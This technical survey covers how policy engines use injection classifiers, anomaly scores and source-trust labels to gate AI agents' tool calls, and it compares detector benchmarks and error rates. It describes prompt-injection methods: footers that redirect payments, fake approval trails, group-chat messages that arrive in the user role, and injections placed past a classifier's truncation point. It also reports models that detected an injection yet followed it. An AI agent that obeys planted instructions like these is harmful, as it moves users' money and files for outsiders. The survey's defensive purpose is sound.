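# Injection classifiers, anomaly scores and source-trust labels as risk signals in AI agents' access decisions

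## What a policy engine decides, and why it uses uncertain evidence

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, and reading the results. The model reads instructions and data as a single stream of text, so anyone who can add text to that stream can try to give it orders. One protection is a policy engine, which is software outside the model that checks each action the agent requests and then allows it, blocks it, or asks a person about it.

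Some of those checks rest on plain facts, such as whether a bank account is on a list of suppliers. Others rest on risk signals, which are evidence about a call or its context that may be wrong. An injection classifier scores how likely a text is to contain planted instructions. An anomaly score measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from a baseline, and a source-trust label records where a piece of data came from and how much the organisation trusts that source. Policy designers have to decide how much influence to give this evidence, and anyone evaluating a policy needs to know how often the evidence is misleading.

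### The agent loop

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, describes the agent's work as a loop. At each step the model reads a context with four parts: the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and everything the environment has returned so far, such as mail, web pages, files and chat messages. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is an action with arguments. For a tool call, a gate computes a decision d = P(C, u) from the context C and the proposed action u. If the gate allows the call, the tool runs and its output is added to the context for the next step. If the gate requires review, the call waits for a person, and if the gate blocks the call, the tool doesn't run.

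Indirect prompt injection exploits the fourth part of the context. The attacker has no access to the agent's instructions, so they put new ones in content that the agent will read while doing someone else's task. Zhao and colleagues used templates such as an ordinary checklist whose last item is malicious, or an email with a made-up trail of approvals. They ran the same 169 attacks with each of five models on OpenClaw, an agent to which they gave email, chat, files, a browser and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the other three models in between. Success also varied widely by channel. All 15 group-chat attacks worked against every model, while instructions in public tutorial posts never worked against four of the five.

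The running example is an office assistant that reads mail, shares files and pays invoices. It handles 200 tasks a day and reads ten tool outputs per task, for a total of 2,000 outputs a day. Two of these outputs contain an injection. These numbers are illustrative. One injection might be in the footer of a supplier's email, with an instruction for any assistant that processes the message to pay the balance into a new account.

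The footer does not move money by itself. Zhao and colleagues place checks at the three points where software can act on it: before the model reads the text, before a requested tool call runs, and after a tool returns its output. The first check can keep the model from seeing the footer. The policy engine operates at the second check, which is the last chance to stop the payment. The third comes too late to stop that payment, but it can record evidence that changes later decisions.

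### What the engine reads and what it returns

A policy engine needs more than the words "pay invoice" to make a useful decision. The one in *LivePI* receives a structured record. In one example, the proposed action is to download an installation script and run it immediately. The record contains the tool's name and family (shell), the full command, the working directory, the verdict of a separate execution check, an estimated cost of $0.002, an injection-detector score of 0.42, and a session-state flag set to "clean". For the office assistant, a similar record would contain the amount, the receiving account, the user's request, and the injection scores and sources of the emails the assistant has read since the task began.

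The engine then checks the record against a set of rules. Each rule looks at one aspect of the record and may require review or a block, and the engine applies the strictest result. A cost above one limit requires review, and a cost above a higher limit leads to a block. If the session has touched sensitive material, a later call that could move data out needs a person's approval. After too many blocked calls in one session, the engine blocks every call that follows. The rule for the detector's score works like the one for cost, with one threshold for review and a higher one for a block.

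With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, turning on the whole defence cut the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks with 899 tool calls, the engine sent 8 calls to review and blocked 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours their defence. They wrote seven custom rules for what their attacks target, such as wallet files, firewall settings and mail, and many of the tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside those rules. The detector's score comes from simple pattern matching, and the drop to zero is not evidence that this score in particular helps, because they report results for the defence as a whole.

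The middle outcome varies most between designs. In Microsoft's *Prompt Injection Detection & Input Security*, a tutorial for its toolkit for governing agents, the engine sends a call with a risk score of 0.7 or more to a person and refuses it if nobody answers in time. Review only helps if the person reads the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely right, but the figure gives little reason to consider review a strong barrier.

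*RATION* (2026), a design for risk-based access control, blocks any call that breaks a hard rule. If a call pushes some measured quantity past a behavioural threshold, the design holds it for one check, in which the agent must reread the user's original request and may then propose the call again. This check needs no human attention, but it relies on the judgement of a model that an injection may already have steered.

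### Cases that fixed rules cannot separate

A fixed rule, such as "Never pay an account that is missing from the supplier list", depends on one fact and always gives the same answer for that fact, however an email is worded. A scored rule, such as "Ask a person if the estimated risk exceeds t", depends on an estimate and on the threshold t that somebody chose.

A fixed rule is better when an action has no legitimate use, but it can't distinguish a harmless call from a harmful one if they match in every field it reads. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to deal with the morning's invoices. One is from a new supplier and gives a genuine account, and another is a forgery that gives the attacker's account. Neither account is on the approved list, so the rule blocks both payments, and someone has to pay the new supplier by hand. But if an injected email requests a second payment to a listed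 supplier for work that nobody did, the rule allows it. File sharing is even harder to cover with a fixed rule, because offices routinely send documents to outside addresses and nobody keeps a complete list of the proper recipients.

A more specific rule narrows this gap. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that carries state from one call to the next, generates a policy from the user's request at the start of each task. "Send the March accounts to our auditor" can then become a rule about one file and one recipient. But "deal with the morning's invoices" gives little indication of which payments are proper. *Sapien* also allows for the possibility that a generated policy will block some legitimate ways of doing the task.

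A policy engine can also apply deterministic rules to an input that is as uncertain as any classifier's score. In *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, a language model rates how well each tool fits the user's intent, on a scale from "direct" to "misaligned", and the policy engine then applies ordinary rules to that rating. If the model's answer is unreadable, the system treats the request as high-risk and misaligned, and denies it.

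Scored rules sometimes block actions they should allow. *POLAR* (2026) gives an example unrelated to injections. Its gate refuses an action that changes data if it finds no complete way to undo the action, or if the undo plan scores below 0.80. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the gate raised the average task reward on airline bookings from 0.351 to 0.462, but lowered it on retail tasks from 0.213 to 0.113.

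### Access by estimated risk, before agents

Security engineers faced this problem with human users before they faced it with AI agents. In 2004 the JASON group, a panel of scientists, reviewed for the US Department of Defense how the government controls classified information. According to The Washington Times (2004), the panel found the rules so unwieldy that frustrated military staff often bypassed them. It wanted access to depend on the risk of each transaction. For example, a cleared person who views a document once on a secure screen poses less risk than the same person with a paper copy. The panel proposed measuring risk in tokens, with one token representing the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document on screen for one day.

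Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, gave the idea a formula:

risk = (probability of damage) × (value of damage)

Cheng and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no decision with a risk scale with two boundaries. The system allows access below the soft boundary and denies it above the hard boundary. In between, it allows access but takes a precaution, such as auditing more closely or counting the risk toward a limit set for that user. They admitted that nobody can work out the true probability of misuse. A policy writer can only rank accesses by how likely misuse seems, then assign probabilities that rise with the rank. They defended this approach by arguing that a fixed clearance is also a guess, since most leaks come from people with high clearance.

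*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* also considers the need for access. The system first estimates the risk based on the person, the equipment and the surroundings, and compares it with the risk the policy accepts for that document. If the risk is too high, the policy may still grant access for a pressing need, as when troops under fire need a piece of information. Finally, the system records each decision and its reasons to improve later decisions. Robert McGraw of the US National Security Agency presented the model at a workshop of NIST, the US standards institute, in September 2009. *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls*, by his agency colleagues Gregory and Loscocco, describes a working prototype with a "risk knob", a control that switches between ready-made policies. The paper leaves the question of how to quantify risk out of scope.

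That is still the hard part, and agents also remove two things the older schemes could rely on. First, people conserve a risk budget partly because they fear an audit, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent has no such fear. Second, a clearance provides at least some information about the person who holds it. The office assistant has the same credentials before and after it reads the forged invoice, so checking its identity cannot reveal that an outsider now directs it. The evidence has to come from the text it read, its next actions, or the source of the text.

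### The three signals

An injection classifier scores text, usually a tool output, using a trained model or hand-written patterns. Microsoft's detector uses patterns, and its developers chose the scores, such as 0.9 for a phrase like "ignore all previous instructions" and 0.7 for fake chat-format markers, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such texts are attacks. Its "strict" setting flags anything from 0.3 and its "balanced" setting anything from 0.5, but the confidences in its list of attack types range from 0.7 to 0.95, so both settings would flag the same texts for those types. A classifier has the advantage of looking for the attack itself, but the attacker chooses the wording, and a legitimate email, such as a security newsletter, may contain the same words.

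An anomaly score measures how unusual the agent's behaviour is, regardless of wording. If the office assistant has paid the same twenty suppliers for a year, a large payment to a new one stands out, but so does a legitimate first payment to a supplier the firm took on yesterday. A worse error is a low score for an attack that resembles routine work. One of the malicious goals in *LivePI* was to send a summary of recent mail to an outsider. In an office where the assistant sends summaries every day, only the address would look unusual.

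Source-trust labels record origin, and the group-chat result shows the harm a wrong label can do. When Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code, they found that messages from other members of a group reached the model in the user role, while tool outputs had their own role. A stranger's message therefore looked like an order from the owner. A correct label would still not have shown that the message was malicious, since most text from strangers is harmless. Labels are more useful in combination. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a session that has handled both untrusted input and sensitive data should have no channel to the outside until the system discards its context. They have not yet tested the proposal, and the restriction would often interfere with an assistant whose job is to read and answer strangers' mail.

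### Counting a detector's errors

All three signals produce two kinds of error, and four measures describe these errors. In an invented example, a developer runs an injection classifier on 1,000 tool outputs, 100 of which contain an attack, and sorts the results by score.

| Score | Attacks | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 70 | 9 |
| 0.5 to below 0.9 | 20 | 45 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 846 |
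| Total | 100 | 900 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 144 outputs, of which 90 are attacks and 54 are harmless.

- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the classifier flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. The other 10 are misses.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags: 54 of 900, or 6%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are attacks: 90 of 144, or 62.5%.

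Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false-positive rate to 1% and increases precision to 89%, but recall drops to 70%. A policy can use both thresholds, blocking anything that scores above 0.9 and sending anything that scores between the two to a person for review.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item. It does not depend on a threshold. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The attack falls in a higher band in 79,290 of them, and the two share a band in 9,990. If each shared pair counts as half, the AUROC is 84,285 / 90,000, or about 0.94. A perfect ranking would give 1 and a random one 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers, but a policy uses particular thresholds, and we can't tell from an AUROC of 0.94 how many harmless mails the classifier flags at those thresholds.

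Precision needs the most care because it depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are attacks. That share is one in ten in the developer's test and one in a thousand in the office. Recall and the false-positive rate can stay the same in the office as in the test if the attacks and the harmless mail are of the same kind. Even then, the test's precision of 62.5% won't hold in the office, because the assistant there reads 1,998 harmless outputs a day and each could trigger a false alarm.

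## Scoring text with an injection classifier

An injection classifier's score can refer to any of three events: the text contains an injection, the injection has influenced the agent, or the agent's next call would do harm. A designer needs to know which event the score refers to before judging how good it is.

The presence of an injection, the agent following it, and harm often don't occur together. In *LivePI*, at least seven in ten attacks on each model failed, although the injection was present each time. An agent can also follow an injection and do something harmless, such as opening a web page mentioned in an email footer. Paying a forged invoice with a false account number does harm, but the invoice may contain no instruction for an injection classifier to detect.

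### Encoders trained on labelled examples

An encoder is a small language model that reads a text and returns a label instead of writing a reply. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a single number z for the whole text. A standard formula turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 3 gives 0.95. Developers take an encoder already trained on general text and train it further on labelled attacks and harmless texts until the attacks score higher. The score is about the first event, the presence of an injection, because the labels record whether a text contains one.

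ProtectAI's detector is an encoder of this kind, built on DeBERTa. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is another, and comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes it as part of an open-source toolkit for protecting agents. The previous version of Prompt Guard was meant to detect any text that might redirect an agent, but it produced too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted. For example, "Please send the balance to the account below" could be an attack or an ordinary business request, depending on the email. Meta therefore narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to explicit tricks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or text that imitates the model's internal formatting, so it is not designed to catch a politely worded injection in a supplier's footer.

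The three versions compare as follows on English attack prompts from a private test set, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 0.98 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The first version has a slightly higher AUROC than the large second version, but at this strict threshold it catches less than a quarter as many attacks. These figures were a strong starting point in 2025, but they are for direct jailbreaks (prompts meant to make the model break its rules), not instructions planted in an agent's mail.

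Chennabasappa and colleagues tested under conditions closer to an agent's by replaying recorded runs of ten models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks. The large Prompt Guard 2 model cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. All of these attacks used one template, and the developers warn that the classifier may do worse against a wider range of attacks.

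### Language models as judges

A general language model can do the same job without special training. The developer shows it the text and asks whether it contains instructions aimed at an AI agent, to be answered "yes" or "no". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can read a score from the two answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.08, the score is 0.9. A differently worded question may give a different score for the same text.

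Many judges return only a yes-or-no answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark of web pages with and without injections, tested sixteen models as detectors. Fifteen returned only a 0 or 1, and one, Jev 1.13, returned a probability. A yes-or-no answer gives the policy no threshold to adjust. A developer can get a rough score by asking several times and counting the yes answers. When building the benchmark, Chen and colleagues asked three models twice each whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes.

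A judge may also refuse to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. If the policy treats a refusal as a flag, the model's false-positive rate on HTML rises from 6.5% to 23.6%. If the policy lets refused pages through, an attacker can get past the judge by including text that makes it refuse.

A developer can have the judge check the agent's actions instead of the incoming text. Meta's toolkit includes an experimental judge called AlignmentCheck, which uses the user's request and the agent's earlier steps to assess whether the action the agent has just chosen serves the request. In one recorded run, a user asked an agent to visit two named websites and send their owners feedback. The agent opened the first site and then tried to open one the user hadn't named, and AlignmentCheck flagged that call.

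With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of hijacked agent runs on Meta's own benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. In the AgentDojo replay, it reduced the attack success rate to 2.9%, lower than Prompt Guard 2 did, but the share of tasks completed fell to 43.1%. Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the scanner flagged the run at any point, so an attack could count as stopped even if the flag came after the agent had made an irreversible payment.

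An action that serves the request can still be harmful. If the user asks the office assistant to handle the morning's invoices, a second payment to a listed supplier looks like part of the job. AlignmentCheck's instructions tell the judge to pass an action when in doubt, so the judge would probably pass this payment.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test assesses a text by its effect on a language model rather than by its wording. The developer gives a test model an instruction with a known answer, such as repeating a secret word and ignoring whatever follows, and then adds the suspect text. If the secret word is missing from the reply, the text has probably diverted the model. DataSentinel, a stricter version, uses a test model trained to be easy to divert, so that even a weak injection makes it fail the test.

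The result is a yes or no on whether the text swayed the test model, which can react differently from the agent. The method also assumes that harmless text won't stop the test model from repeating the secret word, and this assumption is less reliable for long documents.

### Readings of the agent model's internals

An operator who runs an open-weight model can inspect its internal state while it processes the prompt. PIShield and Attention Tracker both do this, using different internal signals.

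PIShield takes the list of numbers that represents the prompt's last token at one chosen layer of the model, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. A linear classifier trained on clean and injected prompts turns these numbers into a probability that the prompt contains an injection. The method needs only one pass through the model, which doesn't have to generate a reply.

Attention Tracker uses the model's attention weights, which measure how much each part of the text contributes to the computation at a given position. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. The developer first finds the heads whose attention shifts away from the user's task when an injection is present. For each of these heads, with A standing for the attention at the end of the prompt:

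focus = A(user's task) / (A(user's task) + A(outside text))

The score is one minus the average focus across heads. If a head gives 0.06 of its attention to the user's task and 0.02 to an email, its focus is 0.75, so on its own it would produce a score of 0.25. If the email's footer reverses the two figures, that score rises to 0.75.

### Attacks that worked and attacks that failed

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested whether such scores reflect the presence of an injection or its influence on the model. They gave two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 2,000 attacks each. Every prompt had a trusted task, such as summarising a document, followed by outside text containing an instruction. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the reply visibly complied with the injected instruction, and 800 succeeded against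 Qwen and 569 against Gemma. The researchers then measured how well each detector separated the successful attacks, and separately the failed ones, from 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format.

They adapted three other methods alongside PIShield and Attention Tracker. J-Lens translates the model's internal state into words it may be about to use and looks for ones such as "injection" and "fraud". Role Confusion measures how far the model represents the outside text as a system message. An exposure probe uses a linear classifier trained on agent runs to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injection. The table gives the AUROC of each.

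| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have nearly the same overall AUROC (0.793 and 0.794), but PIShield mainly detects attacks that the model refused anyway and is much weaker on those that got through. Gupta and Tembey suggest that blunt injections leave a strong trace but are also easy for the model to recognise and reject, while subtler ones leave a weaker trace and have more influence. If so, recall measured over all attacks overstates how much protection a presence detector adds to a model that already resists the obvious ones.

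The explanation doesn't fit the exposure probe, which also learned to detect presence but does better on successful attacks with both models. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording. To get enough successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with versions that had an added line telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. These versions make up 41% of the successes against Gemma but only 7% of those against Qwen. The gap for Attention Tracker is just as wide with Qwen, so the added line can't be the main cause.

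Gupta and Tembey cite *BASIS* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), in which a probe for the presence of an injection reached an AUROC of 1.000 across six models. The same score reached only 0.707 when used to predict which attacks would succeed, while a probe trained on attack outcomes reached 0.953.

A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models on the same attacked pages, once as detectors and once as agents with a task to finish. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2%. The study set a low bar for following, counting any movement toward the injected instruction. Still, an operator can't assume that an agent will resist an injection it can detect, so it makes sense to run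 detection as a separate step and send the result to the policy engine.

None of these experiments measures the third event directly. In Gupta and Tembey's test, an attack counts as successful if the reply complies, whether or not a payment is made. A high Attention Tracker score before a tool call is a reason to suspect the call, but the policy engine still has to check the amount and the account.

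### Which text to scan

Prompt Guard 2 scans the user's messages and the tool outputs. For the office assistant, the tool outputs matter most because they carry text written by strangers. Scanning the user's messages also helps when users paste in outside text or try to misuse the assistant themselves.

Call arguments are a poor place to look for injection wording, except when they contain free text. A payment call holds an account number, an amount and perhaps a reference, all of which may look normal after a successful attack. But if the assistant writes an email that repeats an injection, scanning the message body can keep the injection from reaching the next agent.

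AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning and calls but deliberately excludes tool outputs, because an injection in a tool output could influence the judge as well as the agent. The judge therefore doesn't receive the email behind a payment, so it can't detect, for example, that the account number in the call came from an unsigned footer.

The scanner should also read the text in the form the agent receives. A web page can reach an agent as HTML, Markdown (plain text with light formatting), a screenshot, or an accessibility tree (the outline of text and controls that a browser prepares for screen readers). *BrowseSafe++* contains 38,675 pairs of pages in all four forms. The pages in each pair are the same except that one has an injection, and most of the injections come from live websites. The table shows results for two of the forms, with recall calculated from the published accuracy and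 false-positive rates.

| Detector | HTML: recall | HTML: false positives | Markdown: recall | Markdown: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 94% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 16% | 6.5% |

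The prompted models all received the same instructions, including one to prefer the "safe" label unless malicious intent was clear, but their false-positive rates still range from about 1% to 69%. Changing a judge's model can therefore shift its operating point substantially even when the prompt stays the same.

The form of the page also changes which attacks get caught. Although every form contained the full injection, recall on Markdown fell by 14 to 16 points for attacks that assign the agent a new role or advertise a tool to it, and by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single text form and 88% when a flag on any of the three text forms counted as a detection, but then the false alarms from all three forms count too. Screenshots are harder for some models. GPT-5.4 nano's F1, a combined measure of precision and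 recall on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 78 on its best text form to 38 on screenshots.

BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector at the top of the table, is a small model with 0.8 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues trained on 29,500 of the pairs. The training penalises the model for a wrong label and for failing to score an attacked page clearly higher than its clean twin. This keeps the detector from relying on a page's topic or layout, since the twins share both. Part of its lead comes from being trained on the same collection as the test pages, which the other models were not. The collection also favours detectable attacks. Its live pages came from a browser agent that kept only pages flagged by its own classifier or matched by one of 25 text patterns. An injection missed by both could not enter the benchmark, so recall on the open web is probably lower.

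There is little evidence on how well classifiers detect injections in languages other than English. English appears in 34,457 of the 38,675 injections, while Hindi appears in 18 and Finnish in one. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a detector works on Finnish email. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and its page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to use that mismatch as a cue. Meta also tested Prompt Guard 2 on attacks machine-translated into eight languages. The small version's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.942, while the large version's, which builds on a multilingual encoder, did not fall.

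### Long documents

Encoders of this type commonly process at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 380 English words. That covers a short email, but a contract or a long thread can run to 10,000 tokens. If the software cuts the text off at the limit, the score is based on only about the first 5% of such a document.

An attacker can place an injection past the point where a classifier truncates its input without making the attack less effective. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) placed the same injection at different points in long documents and gave the documents to an undefended model. In code reviews, the attack succeeded 53% of the time when the injection was on the first line and 87% when it was on the last. In email threads, the rates were 62% and 70%.

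*LongPIBench* also tests nine detectors on papers, CVs, email threads and code changes, with 100 synthetic documents for each task. The injections are written to look like messages from someone in authority, such as a conference chair or a senior engineer. The ranges below cover the four tasks.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT-based encoder | 100% | 0% |
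| Known-answer test | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |

Four of the nine detectors give the same answer for every document, so they are useless here. Two of those four are encoders of the same general type, but one flags everything and the other flags nothing, so the design alone does not predict which way a detector will fail. A detector could miss every attack because its input is truncated or because the signal is too weak to stand out in so much ordinary text. The known-answer test may flag everything because a long document alone can make the test model fail to repeat the secret word.

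A threshold that produces few false positives on one set of texts can produce many on another. Meta reported a 1% false-positive rate for Prompt Guard 2, but in this test the classifier flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless documents, and it flagged every real email from the Enron archive. The texts differ from Meta's in kind and length, and the thresholds may differ too, but an operator who relied on the published figure would still see far more false positives than expected on documents like these.

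The results for Attention Tracker and PIShield are consistent with the comparison of successful and failed attacks. Nearly all of these attacks succeed without a defence, and Attention Tracker misses fewer of them than PIShield on three of the four tasks. Attention Tracker also flags far more harmless documents, so the difference in missed attacks may be partly due to the methods' thresholds. *LongPIBench* does not include agents that call tools. *BrowseSafe++* reports better results for a detector designed for long pages.

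The usual remedy is to split the document into pieces, score each one, and flag the document if any piece crosses the threshold. This finds injections wherever they sit, but each piece is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless piece has a probability f of being flagged and the pieces are independent, a harmless document with k pieces has this chance of being flagged:

1 − (1 − f)^k

A document of 10,000 tokens splits into 20 pieces of up to 512 tokens. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces (f = 1%), the chance that it flags at least one piece of a harmless document is 18%. If the pieces overlap by half, so that an injection on a boundary appears whole in one of them, there are 39 pieces and the chance is 32%. Neighbouring pieces resemble each other, so the real figures should be somewhat lower. To keep the false-positive rate for the whole document at 1%, the rate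 for each of the 20 separate pieces would need to be about 0.05%, and few test sets are large enough to measure a rate that low.

Liu and colleagues tried splitting the text into pieces of several sizes. With smaller pieces, the detectors missed fewer injections but raised more false alarms, and no size gave any of the detectors a good balance.

BrowseSafe-Guard handles this problem by setting its threshold on scores for whole pages. It scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest score as the page's score, so the threshold already accounts for the extra chances of a false alarm on pages with many windows. With a stricter threshold, the false-positive rate was 0.8% on HTML and 0.9% on Markdown. This approach works if the harmless pages used to choose the threshold are about as long as the ones the agent will read. If an operator sets the threshold on short emails and then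 scans contracts, the longer text will produce more false alarms, as the formula above describes.

### Delay and cost

The large version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the small version takes 19. Scoring ten short tool outputs per task would delay the office assistant by about 0.9 seconds with the large version and 0.2 with the small one. A contract split into 20 pieces takes 1.8 seconds with the large version if the pieces are scored one after another, and less if they are scored together. BrowseSafe-Guard takes between 81 and 213 milliseconds to score a whole page, depending on the form.

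A general model costs much more than a dedicated classifier. Chen and colleagues put the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages and that of frontier models at $19 to $181. If the assistant's 2,000 outputs a day were as long as the test pages, scoring them would cost about $0.36 a day with BrowseSafe-Guard and $38 to $361 with a frontier model. Most emails are shorter than those pages, so both would cost less.

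A detector that reads the agent's internals doesn't need a second model, but it can still add delay. PIShield can use the forward pass the agent's model already makes. Attention Tracker needs the full attention weights, which the fastest attention implementations don't return, so the operator has to run the model in a slower mode.

AlignmentCheck has to run after every action, and two successive calls took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds in one of Meta's recorded runs. Its developers were looking at ways to run it only when the stakes are high. For the office assistant, it could check payments and files shared outside the firm, while a calendar lookup would get only the quick scan of its output.

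## Scoring departures from typical behaviour

Attackers can word an injection in many ways, but most injections do damage only if the agent calls a tool. An anomaly score therefore compares the agent's actions with a baseline of typical behaviour, which can come from the agent's past sessions, from similar agents, or from the plan implied by the user's request.

### Ideas from intrusion detection

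Security researchers used baselines of normal behaviour long before AI agents existed. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed building a statistical profile of each user from a computer's audit records and flagging activity that didn't fit it. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues profiled programs instead of people. They recorded the short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) that a program such as a mail server makes in normal operation, and treated sequences not in that record as signs of an intrusion. A mail server repeats a few tasks, so its record soon becomes fairly complete, while a person's habits vary and change.

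An AI agent that compiles the same report every night behaves much like the mail server, so a record of past sequences should describe it well. The office assistant takes requests in plain language from people whose work changes, so its behaviour varies more, as a person's does.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detectors based on machine learning were so rare in working network security. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new, that normal traffic is extremely varied, and that an unusual event is often harmless. All three problems carry over to agents, as does Stefan Axelsson's warning from 2000 that when intrusions are rare, even a small false-positive rate makes most alarms false. But an agent's operator, unlike a network monitor, has a written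 statement of what the user wants. A detector can compare the agent's actions with that request, or run the agent again without the request.

### The surprise of a tool call

The simplest baseline counts how often one tool call follows another. Suppose the office assistant's records contain 500 mail-readings. A reply came next 300 times and an external file share once, so the estimated probabilities are 0.6 and 0.002. A standard measure of surprise is

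surprise = −log₂(probability)

which gives 0.7 bits for the reply and 9.0 bits for the share. Each additional bit means that the event is half as likely.

If an injected email makes the assistant share a client's file with an outsider, the call scores 9.0 bits. A user's first legitimate external share, such as sending a contract to a new lawyer, also scores 9.0 because the score measures rarity, not intent. If the hijacked assistant instead replies to the attacker's email with confidential figures, the call counts as an ordinary reply and scores 0.7. The operator could record "reply to a known contact" and "reply to a new address" as separate events, but finer categories need more history to give reliable estimates.

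A session contains many calls, so a detector has to combine their scores. In a session with nine transitions at 0.7 bits and one at 9.0, the average is only about 1.5, so a few routine steps can hide the unusual one. Taking the highest score avoids this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the same rule to a different problem, detecting runs that are going to fail. Its monitor records the model's internal state before each action, measures the distance from the average successful run in standard deviations, and gives the whole run the score of its least normal step. However, a long session has more chances to produce one high score, as a long document does when a classifier scans it in pieces.

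A table of transitions also ignores everything before the last call. Sharing a file may be normal after the assistant has opened a contract but suspicious after it has opened the payroll, even if it read an email in between. Sequence models address this by keeping a summary of all earlier calls. One kind predicts the next call, and the detector computes surprise from the predicted probability as before. Another kind, an autoencoder, compresses a sequence and tries to rebuild it. If it was trained on normal sequences, it should rebuild unusual ones badly, so the detector uses the error as the score.

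### Baselines from past runs

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) built a baseline from a staging period in which people used an agent normally. The software turned the recorded runs into a graph of permitted tool sequences. It also learned patterns for each tool's inputs, and limits on attributes such as processing time. A call that falls outside the graph or the patterns violates the policy, so departure from the baseline is effectively binary.

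Abaev and colleagues tried the method on a research assistant and an IT support agent, with 60 staging runs for each. The policies caught 18 of 20 misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 harmless ones. Half of those rejections involved inputs up to five times longer than expected or processing up to ten times slower, and the other half involved legitimate sequences that hadn't come up in staging. In six more harmless runs, the policy flagged mistakes by the agent's model, such as inventing a file name. They count these six separately because the agent had made real errors, but anyone handling the alerts would still have seen 14 from 80 harmless requests, or 17.5%.

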